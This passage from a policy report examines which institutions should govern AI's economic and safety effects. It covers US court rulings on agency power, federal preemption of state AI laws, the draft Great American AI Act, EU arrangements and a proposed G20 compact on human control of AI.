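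| President and safety institutes | Statutes and limited constitutional powers | Direct for the president, indirect for institutes | Good on dangerous abilities | Fast | President needs money from Congress; institutes rely largely on cooperation |
| Central bank | Interest rates and banking | Weak by design | Good on the whole economy | Quick to act, slow to have an effect | Can't tax or pay benefits |
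| Statistical agencies | Collecting and publishing data | Indirect | Good on jobs, poor on AI use | Monthly or slower | Very limited |
| AI companies | Their own products | None | Best on models and customers | Fast | Can pay, and can restrict customers |
| Citizens' assemblies | Usually only advice | Representative but unelected | Depends on the experts they hear | Months | Neither |

Mobley's case shows the strengths and limits of courts. Judge Lin could make Workday answer one man's complaint, but she won't hear the motions about his class action until four years after he sued. Her decision won't bind other vendors, and no judge could create a jobseeker's allowance for the town's young people.

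Companies can change a model overnight and can see which tasks customers give it, but they have their own interests and nobody elected them. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in mid-2024. In the second round, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only one respondent in that round came from industry, so the result is weak evidence of what companies think. One respondent explained their distrust by saying that developers had promised Britain early access to their models for testing and then hadn't provided it. A safety institute that depends on such promises has expertise but can't compel developers to give it access.

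### Why agencies can't stretch old statutes

The White House has proposed relying on existing agencies to regulate AI. These agencies have staff, expertise and the power to punish, and this approach can work for a biased hiring tool, which Title VII already covers. But no statute gives any agency the task of managing an economic transformation, and two recent court decisions make it hard to find such a power in older laws.

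The first is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) base pollution limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had always taken this to mean measures that make a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that a "system" could also mean shifting production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It set limits that no existing coal plant could meet without such a shift, and projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030.

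Six justices held that the EPA had no such power. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The justices noted that the EPA had found its new power in vague words in a rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly rejected a similar programme. The agency had also admitted that transmitting and distributing electricity was outside its usual expertise.

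Suppose the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, forbade large employers to replace more than 5% of their staff with AI in a year, on the grounds that unemployment damages people's health. A court would almost certainly strike down the rule. The agency has always regulated how safe jobs are, not whether they exist, and it has no special knowledge of labour markets. Congress has also considered several bills on AI and jobs without giving the agency this power. The agency could still act against an employer whose AI-controlled forklifts hit people, because that is an ordinary safety hazard.

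Justice Elena Kagan objected in her dissent that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can respond to new and big problems. Her argument is a good one for carbon dioxide, which the EPA was regulating as pollution under a pollution law. It gives less support to the 5% rule, because losing a job to software isn't a workplace danger.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing businesses challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who collected data on their boats. The lower courts had thought the statute ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading, as the 1984 *Chevron* decision required if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can still learn from an agency's view, especially on matters within its expertise, but they can't defer to it merely because the wording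 is unclear.

A benefits law might cover people who have "lost employment". The Labor Department might read that to include the town's young people, who lost the chance of a job. A judge following *Chevron* might have accepted that reading as reasonable. Now she has to choose the best reading, which would probably exclude people who never had the jobs.

Discrimination claims are less affected by the change. Lin interpreted the word "agent" herself when she decided that Mobley could sue Workday. Judges still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact, so an agency's finding about how often a tool rejected older applicants can carry more weight than its opinion about what a statute means.

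Agencies have even less power over taxes and spending. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government can't spend money from the Treasury without Congress's approval. A regulator that found overwhelming evidence of displacement could publish it and ask for a benefits programme, but it couldn't start one.

### What a central bank can do

Central banks can act without waiting for a legislature. When a central bank cuts interest rates, borrowing becomes cheaper, households and companies spend more, and companies hire people to meet the demand. Lower rates can help an insurance office rehire clerks after a recession has reduced its customers, but they help much less if the office still has its customers and uses AI to answer them.

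Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made this distinction in February 2026 in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*. She said AI could keep economic growth strong while unemployment rises. That unemployment might not reflect weak demand, so cutting interest rates might not reduce it without adding to inflation. She suggested that education and workforce policy might be better suited to the problem.

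Suppose AI displaces 500,000 clerks. They then spend less, so shops and restaurants lay off another 200,000 people. Lower interest rates can help the shops and restaurants recover. They can also help the clerks if growing businesses need people with their skills. But if the new vacancies are for electricians and nurses, further rate cuts will push up wages and prices in those fields well before many clerks can retrain.

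Inflation can also rule out a rate cut that would otherwise help. A week before Cook's speech, another Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, said that if the labour market stayed stable, he wanted evidence that goods price inflation was falling sustainably before considering further rate cuts.

The Fed can't directly decide who receives the gains from AI. It can't tax a developer's profits, send money to a displaced clerk, or make a hospital share its savings with its staff. Lower rates tend to raise the prices of shares and houses, which benefits people who already own them. Cook still expects the distribution of income to matter to the Fed, because the interest rate that keeps the economy steady could fall if well-off consumers receive a larger share. The Fed would have to account for that when setting rates, but changing the distribution would be up to Congress.

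### OpenAI's two schools of thought

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) suggests that the right institutions depend on how quickly AI develops. It describes two schools of thought. The first regards AI as a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving people time to adapt. In that case, ordinary policy should work, and governments should encourage innovation, protect the privacy of conversations with AI, and stop bad actors from misusing powerful systems.

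OpenAI applied this view to AI about as capable as late-2025 systems. It wanted that technology to spread everywhere, so it argued that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens relative to what already exists". This would leave discrimination, fraud and product liability law in place, but it would also leave gaps such as a rejected applicant's lack of evidence largely unfilled.

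The second school of thought expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to develop and spread faster than anything before it. OpenAI said most of the first school's policies would still be useful, but reasoned that typical regulation can't be expected to do much if society can't adapt in the normal way. AI companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branches and related agencies of several countries, including their safety institutes.

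OpenAI gave bioterrorism and AI that improves itself as examples of what this cooperation should cover. It didn't mention wages, taxes or benefits there, although elsewhere in the same text it said the economic transition might be very difficult and the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change. It also said the overriding aim should be "accountability to public institutions", though the way to achieve this might have to differ from the past. So OpenAI was not arguing that presidents should run the economy.

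OpenAI addressed the economic side in its April 2026 paper. The automatic benefits it proposed would need legislation. But The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that the paper also included plans for containing rogue AI, which are closer to the executive role in the earlier text. Critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Their suspicion is easier to understand given the November text, in which OpenAI asked for little new regulation of the products it was then selling.

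On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would be much more restrictive than anything the company wanted for the AI of 2025, but they fit the second school. They also make the choice of institution more pressing, since the companies bound by the limits shouldn't be the only ones setting them.

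### From speed to executive power

The argument for executive leadership is that AI may change faster than legislatures and regulators can respond, and that executives should take the lead because they can respond faster. Many people outside the industry accept the first part. In the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. But the respondents didn't conclude that executives should take over. When asked how to keep Europe's AI Act up to date, they gave the highest rating to providing enough resources for the authorities that enforce it.

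The argument is strong for bioterrorism. If a safety institute finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, officials may have only days to act, much of the evidence may be secret, and compensation wouldn't bring back anyone who died. The decision is also narrow, because officials can restrict one model without redesigning the tax system.

It is much weaker for wages and jobs. The gap among young Americans in exposed occupations took three and a half years to reach 19%. A faster collapse is possible, but if Congress passed a trigger in advance, benefits would start without a president's permission. Congress can also act quickly. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency, it passed an enormous relief package that included an extra $600 a week for unemployed people. Much of the delay came afterwards, from the states'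 old payment systems. But Congress moved that fast because the crisis was sudden and obvious, and a slow loss of entry-level jobs might never create the same urgency.

Being able to act quickly doesn't give an institution legal power either. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs. The law let him "regulate" imports, but in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that this didn't include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution's framers "did not vest any part of the taxing power in the Executive Branch". He and two colleagues added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergencies. The other three justices in the majority thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

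A president who tried to tax AI companies under the same law would have an even weaker case. The law covers threats that come mainly from outside the United States, while much of the displacement would come from American companies selling software to American employers.

The tariffs also show the risk of letting one person act quickly. Trump raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% within a week of imposing it, and to 125% the next day. Until the Court ruled about ten months later, importers had to pay or change their plans. Companies and workers would face similar uncertainty if a president could change the tax on AI from one day to the next.

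Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), a post expressing personal views, that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A government that could automate its police and bureaucracy and collect its revenue from data centres would need that cooperation much less. People might keep the right to vote and still lose most of their influence. Ball therefore wants powers that check one another, and wants collective action against the most serious risks to be as narrow as possible.

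This forecast is about machines that governments don't yet have, but it matters to the choice between institutions now. Giving an executive control over the taxes used to replace lost wages would be more serious than giving it temporary authority over a dangerous model, because that control would bring lasting power over people who had already lost their bargaining power at work.

### Letting the public choose

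In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026), the advocacy group Economic Security Project says that managing the transition is "a choice the public should make" and that a small set of corporations shouldn't dictate how AI is used. It cites polling in which 57% of voters want more government oversight even if technology advances more slowly, and 58% agree that the government's top priority should be funding new jobs and basic needs for displaced workers, even if that limits the profits of American tech companies.

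The principle is sound for taxes and benefits. But the polls show only that voters want the government to act, not which tax they would accept or how much they would pay themselves. "The public" also isn't an institution that can pass a law. Elections give Congress its authority, but each voter must choose one candidate based on immigration, health care, prices and many other issues, so the results reveal little about what voters want done with the gains from AI.

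A citizens' assembly can consider one question at a time. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly's 99 randomly chosen members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, then recommended changing the law. Voters approved the change. Parliament and the electorate still made the decision, but the assembly had given them a considered answer to a question that politicians had avoided for years.

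The Economic Security Project asks whether a four-day week would mean four days' pay, which is a suitable question for an assembly. Economists can estimate what a shorter week would cost a hospital, but they can't tell a nurse how much pay a free Friday is worth. An assembly would be worse at deciding whether a model can help make a virus, because its members would have to take most of the evidence on trust.

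Ojanen and colleagues found that most of their expert respondents considered new participatory bodies desirable but were less confident that they would happen. When the respondents ranked priorities for AI governance, participation came last. One said it was even more important to define how these bodies' recommendations would feed into decisions. A legislature could address that concern by promising in advance to debate an assembly's proposals and publish its reasons for rejecting any of them.

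### Expert bodies with delegated powers

Neither Congress nor an assembly can adjust a complicated programme every month. Congress can leave that to an expert body, but the Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" by making clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority.

The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telecommunications companies must pay into it. A group called Consumers' Research argued that the payments were taxes and needed a stricter rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the FCC replied that the law specified who had to pay, what the money was for and which principles the agency had to follow. The Court upheld the fund.

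Congress could design an AI levy in a similar way. It might choose which companies pay, define the benefits the levy funds, and let an expert board set the rate each year, up to 3%. If the benefits cost $4 billion and taxable revenue was $200 billion, the board would set the rate at 2%. If revenue fell to $160 billion, the board could raise the rate to 2.5% without waiting for Congress to vote. Congress would still have decided who pays whom, and the board would handle the forecasts and calculations.

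*Loper Bright* leaves room for this because judges must respect a power that Congress has actually delegated, within constitutional limits. *Consumers' Research* is also encouraging. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggested that the Court was losing interest in stricter limits on delegation, probably because the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine already limit agencies. Both developments work against vague old statutes, so a specific new statute is much safer.

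Keeping an expert body independent is now harder. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can dismiss FTC commissioners without showing misconduct or poor performance. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies in the same way. This would almost certainly apply to a board that set an AI levy, because issuing binding rules for private companies counts as executive power.

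The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, the Court relied on a tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics that goes back to the country's first national banks. Congress couldn't easily claim the same tradition for a new AI board. Giving the Fed the job would be risky, because a central bank that decided who gains and who loses would weaken its claim to independence from politics.

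Congress still has some ways to limit a president's control. It can require Senate approval of the members, set procedures for making rules, or require a large majority for a decision. For example, a five-member board with three members from the president's party might need four votes to change the levy, so at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But a president who disliked the levy could dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three would be too few to act. The statute should therefore include a default rate that applies whenever the board can't act.

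Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the *Slaughter* majority but questioned whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. That is a good reason to write narrow delegations from now on, but not to give up on expertise, because the alternative is for Congress to fix a rate and leave it unchanged for years, or for the president to choose one for political reasons.

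### Assigning six decisions

The table assigns six decisions based on the five criteria. Some of the lead bodies would need new powers. Congress should specify when the executive may restrict a dangerous model, since a judge might find that an older emergency law doesn't cover it. Those powers should expire unless Congress renews them, so that a real emergency doesn't lead to permanent control. For bias complaints, the applicant needs to be able to bypass the lead agency as well as appeal its decisions, in case the agency stops pursuing such claims, as the EEOC did.

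| Decision | Lead body | Check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a hiring tool discriminate against an applicant? | Federal or state civil-rights agency | Courts, including a private lawsuit if the agency does nothing |
| Has unemployment reached the level that triggers longer benefits? | Statistical agency | Published methods, outside audits and a legal fallback for missing data |
| Should the government restrict a model that could help someone make a biological weapon? | Executive, with advice from a safety institute | Court review, reports to Congress and an expiry date |
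| Should interest rates fall because consumers are spending less? | Central bank | Goals in statute and regular testimony to Congress |
| What should next year's AI levy be, within limits that Congress has set? | Expert board | Courts, a maximum rate and a default rate |
| Should there be a new tax on AI, and who should receive the money? | Congress, after hearing from a citizens' assembly | Presidential veto, constitutional review and elections |

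## Dividing authority between states, national governments and international bodies

Choosing between a court, an agency and a legislature does not settle which level of government should act. For example, a rejected job applicant can complain to the EEOC or to a state civil-rights agency, and both Congress and a state legislature can tax an AI company.

States often learn about present harms first, because victims go to local courts and officials. A bad state law also does limited damage. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, at no cost to employers in Ohio. States can also copy what works. California passed a law in 2025 that makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans, and New York and Illinois passed similar ones.

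The main argument for a national rule is that companies sell the same software everywhere. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $3 million sells a hiring tool in 30 states, and each state requires its own bias test at $20,000. The tests would cost $600,000, which is a fifth of the start-up's revenue but only 0.02% of the revenue of a $3 billion rival. So far only four states have their own AI employment laws, so the start-up would pay $80,000, a real burden but a much smaller one than warnings about fifty sets of state rules suggest.

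Who should handle economic disruption depends more on who can raise money. In the state with 3 million workers where AI adds 171,000 people to the unemployed, paying each of them $500 a week for 26 weeks would cost $2.2 billion. That is about $740 per worker if the state pays alone, but $13 per worker if the whole country pays. Almost every state also has to balance its budget, so it would have to raise taxes or cut services just as its income fell. In 2025 California still owed the federal government about $20 billion it had borrowed to pay unemployment benefits during the pandemic. A state could try to tax the AI companies instead, but their offices and profits may be elsewhere. States are still useful for running the programmes, since staff at local employment offices know which employers are hiring.

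Some effects of AI cross national borders. A virus made with the help of a model in one country can kill people in another, and a fraudster who clones voices may be outside the jurisdiction of the victim's police. International agreements make most sense for problems like these, and are rarely needed for local ones such as a biased hiring tool in Denver.

### Preemption and the attempts to stop state AI laws

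Preemption is the rule that US federal law overrides state law. ChangeLab Solutions' *Preemption* distinguishes a federal floor, which states may exceed, from a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. Federal law on airline fares is a ceiling, because Congress has barred states from regulating them. According to ChangeLab Solutions, business groups tend to prefer ceilings, because a floor makes them meet a federal standard without protecting them from stricter state ones.

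Congress can also override state laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium exempted general laws and laws that made AI easier to use, but it would have made Colorado's anti-discrimination duties unenforceable. Senators tied it to federal funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, the state that passed the ELVIS Act, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

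The opposition was less solid than the lopsided vote suggests. Many Republicans voted for removal only after the compromise had collapsed, and by November some were trying again to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

President Trump then acted through the executive branch. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his order of December 11, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

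The order could not cancel a state law on its own, because preemption has to come from the Constitution, Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. Trump therefore looked for that power in existing statutes. He told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The order gave Colorado's original law as an example, arguing that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. But a hiring tool's ranking is a judgment about who would do the job well, so telling the tool to ignore postcodes does not make the ranking false. After *Loper Bright*, judges would also decide for themselves whether the FTC's reading was right.

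The order also called for a legislative proposal, which Trump's advisers published in March 2026 as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate how companies develop AI, penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They could still decide where data centres go, set rules for their own use of AI, and enforce general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. Congress would rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new rulemaking body for AI.

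CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026) notes that the proposal is not binding and that its categories are vague. In particular, it is unclear how the rule on otherwise lawful activities would apply to hiring. Employers can generally reject applicants without explanation, but Colorado's new law requires one when software materially influenced the decision. A company could therefore argue that the state was burdening a lawful activity only because it involved AI. If that argument succeeded, a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination but would lose the explanation that might show her she had a case. Existing agencies wouldn't make up for that loss if the EEOC continues to avoid disparate-impact claims.

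California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has vetoed some AI bills, but his office condemned the framework. According to the Daily Herald, his spokesperson called consumer protection "a core state responsibility".

Under the framework, Congress would help workers by adding AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programmes, expanding research into how AI changes the tasks people do, and supporting land-grant universities in running demonstration projects and programmes for young people. The framework contains no benefits, wage insurance, taxes or triggers. It might give the town's young people a better apprenticeship, if a local employer offered one.

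The framework could also make it harder for states to help displaced workers. Replacing a clerk with a cheaper method is lawful without AI, so a company might argue that a state tax on replacing staff with AI unduly burdens a lawful activity. The outcome in court would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If judges accepted the argument, states would lose one way to fund that help without getting any federal money in return.

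Blackburn's own bill, released two days before the framework, shows that federal law can override state law more narrowly. Its child-safety rules would displace only state laws that conflict with them and would let states set stricter protections for children (Steptoe, 2026). The bill would also require reports on jobs lost to AI.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft would give the federal government duties and staff as well as the power to override state law.

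Its main duties apply to developers of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The draft defines these partly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there might be an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every six months, a licensed auditor would check whether the largest developers were following their plans and whether the plans were good enough.

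Penalties could reach $1 million a day, a serious threat to a developer with annual revenue of $500 million but only about ten minutes' revenue for one with $50 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would license the auditors. Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million.

The workforce part resembles the PREPARE Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Labor Department would also choose at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and forecast employment in each two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. If the forecasters judged their uncertainty well, about nine of every 15 results would fall inside the ranges over time. If only three did, Congress would know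 not to trust the forecasts. The department would have to keep all the forecasts in a public archive, so the inaccurate ones would stay on record.

The draft would require employers to say in mass-layoff notices when AI was a "substantial factor" and to estimate what share of the job losses it caused. It contains no new benefits for those workers, but it would give the Labor Department a year to study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" modelled on the one for workers who lost their jobs to trade. The study would have to cover how workers prove they are eligible, which was the trade programme's worst problem.

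In exchange for these duties, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The override would end after three years. It would not cover general laws, court-made remedies or rules on how people use AI after its release.

The sponsors want a single standard for the companies that build the most powerful systems, and want it to survive a change of government. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that policy for such a technology will last only "if it's written by both parties". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says state attorneys general could enforce the federal standard too, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". State enforcement is a good feature, given what happened to disparate-impact claims after the EEOC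 lost interest in them. The FAQ also describes the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, supports the federal duties and opposes the override. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He argues that states can't match the federal government's expertise. Illinois requires audits, for example, but its law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, who may therefore compete to be lenient. California's law has a similar weakness, since Elon Musk's xAI can comply by publishing a cursory, general plan.

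Bullock also cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls that June to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials were improvising with powers meant for other purposes, and the company got no hearing.

He objects that the override covers too much. Under the draft, development includes setting a model's training goals, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. He thinks judges would probably ask what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The ban was formally about sales, but the Court held that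 in practice it dictated how the slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not allow states to do. Similarly, a state rule about offering a chatbot might count as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining the model.

Bullock worries even more that the override would block laws states have not written yet. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and during the three years of the override AI may create dangers that no existing law addresses. He would support Congress replacing state laws with its own if it did so only for catastrophic risk. The sponsors may believe the draft already does roughly this, and if so, they could make that clear in the text.

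Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, complained more broadly to Roll Call that the draft turns a minimum standard into a maximum. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry and labour groups have also objected to the draft.

### Which state remedies would survive

A national law about future systems can remove state protection against harms that are happening now. The draft's federal duties would do little to replace that protection. A hiring tool could wrongly reject 100,000 people without meeting the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, because rejection is not bodily injury or property damage. How much protection people would lose therefore depends on the draft's exceptions for state laws.

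| State law or claim | Probable result under the draft |
|---|---|
| The Raines' negligence and product claims against OpenAI | Survive, because the draft preserves court-made remedies |
| Mobley's discrimination claims under California law | Survive as claims under a general law |
| Illinois' ban on discriminatory use of AI by employers | Survives as a rule on use |
| New York's disclosure rule for AI layoffs | Survives as a rule on use |
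| Colorado's notices and human review | Disputed, but most would probably survive |
| Idaho's safety rules for chatbots | Uncertain |
| Texas' ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse images | Probably falls |
| California's rule that developers summarise their training data | Falls |

Bullock thinks Colorado's law would almost certainly be invalidated. That seems too pessimistic about the notice and review requirements, because an employer can explain a rejection or have a trained person reconsider it without changing the model's training. Any duties that Colorado places on developers before release would be more vulnerable. The chatbot laws may survive if companies can comply by adding an age check or a filter after release, because a judge could then treat them as rules on use. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to be harder to tell whether a law regulates use when it requires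 changes to training, testing or design before release.

Texas's general laws against child sexual abuse material would still apply to anyone who made or shared the images, but the state would lose the power to act earlier, against someone who builds a system to make them.

California's training-data rule matters more to people with legal claims. Before the illustrator can sue over copying, she has to find out whether the image generator's developer used her pictures. A published summary of the training data might give her a reason to investigate. The draft would leave her copyright claim intact but remove one of the few ways to get evidence for it. Trahan's office defends the change by saying that California's rule applies to small and open-source developers as well as large ones. That is a reason to exempt small developers, which Congress could do while keeping the rule for the others.

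Lawsuits over deaths could also become harder to win. If the draft blocked a state law on how companies train or test chatbots, plaintiffs could no longer use breaches of that law to claim negligence per se.

Even an explicit exception for lawsuits may not protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver argued that her car was defective because it had no airbag. The federal car-safety statute preserved liability under court-made law, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict for the driver would have conflicted with that policy. An AI company might similarly argue that a jury can't find safety testing inadequate if a federally licensed auditor has approved it. The argument would be weak in the Raines' case if the audit covered only risks to more than 50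 people. It would be stronger if the Commerce Department later set detailed standards for ordinary chatbot safety.

The danger to present remedies is therefore real but much smaller than under the 2025 moratorium. Most people could still sue. They would mainly lose duties that prevent harm during development or help victims get evidence. Congress could reduce that loss by listing the state laws it wants to replace, preserving state disclosure rules, and stating that passing an audit is no defence to a lawsuit.

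### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They take control in January 2027. Congress has enacted neither a general override of state AI laws nor the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends will lapse, including the bills on benefits, public jobs and AI funds, which their sponsors would have to reintroduce.

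Federal duties have become more likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the chances of strong AI legislation are now much higher, although he doubts AI decided many votes outside certain local contests. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver those rules.

Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto a bill. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even then, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if everyone voted. They would also be four votes short of the 60 needed to end Senate debate on most bills. Congress can pass taxes and spending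 through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so an AI levy could pass without 60 votes, but Trump could still veto it.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as a reason to expect a lighter law that both sides can accept. The draft contains the obvious bargain, which gives Democrats federal duties on companies and Trump some preemption of state laws. But Democrats now have less reason to give up state laws for small concessions, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

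Better labour-market data may be easier to agree on, because Trump's framework, Blackburn's bill and the Obernolte-Trahan draft all include some form of it. CSET expected both parties to support research on how AI changes people's tasks. This information would help officials see displacement, but Congress would still have to fund a response. Until Congress acts, companies will still face different state laws.

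### The European Union and the G20

The European Union divides authority more clearly than the United States does. It sets common rules for products sold across its 27 countries, so a hiring tool will face the same high-risk duties in France as in Denmark once those duties start. National authorities do much of the enforcement. Member states generally can't add their own restrictions on matters the AI Act covers, but they can pass rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better. American legislators could copy this combination.

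EU countries still set their own unemployment benefits and most of their own taxes. The EU's treaties protect each country's right to decide the basic principles of its social security system, and EU tax laws generally need every government's consent. Clerks in Denmark and Romania who lose their jobs to the same AI product may therefore receive very different help. This arrangement lets each country choose how much to tax and spend, but a country with heavy job losses must cover most of the cost itself, even if another country taxes the AI company's profits.

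The EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund uses shared money to help pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. A typical application needs at least 200 displaced workers, so the town's forty missing vacancies would not qualify. In a bigger crisis, governments can agree to do more. During the pandemic, the EU borrowed about €98 billion and lent it to 19 member states, mainly to support workers whose hours had been cut. Those countries have to repay the loans.

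Britain wants an agreement among a wider group of countries. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

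Those subjects suit an international agreement, since one country's precautions offer limited protection if a developer elsewhere loses control of a system. But the G20 works by consensus and can't punish a member that breaks a promise. The compact would become enforceable only if countries wrote its terms into their own laws. In the United States, Congress would have to do this, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft already covers incident reports and independent checks.

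The announced subjects do not include taxes or benefits, although the G20 backed a 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Under that agreement, a company with $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5% would pay $500 million there, and other countries could collect up to about $1 billion more. A similar agreement could stop AI companies from moving their profits to avoid a levy. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the minimum tax, and many of the largest AI companies are American.

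Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Waiting may be sensible for limits on self-improving systems, which Britain can't control alone, but it makes less sense for giving British applicants a right to know why software rejected them, since Parliament could do that without other countries' agreement.

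## Whether work on one task weakens the other

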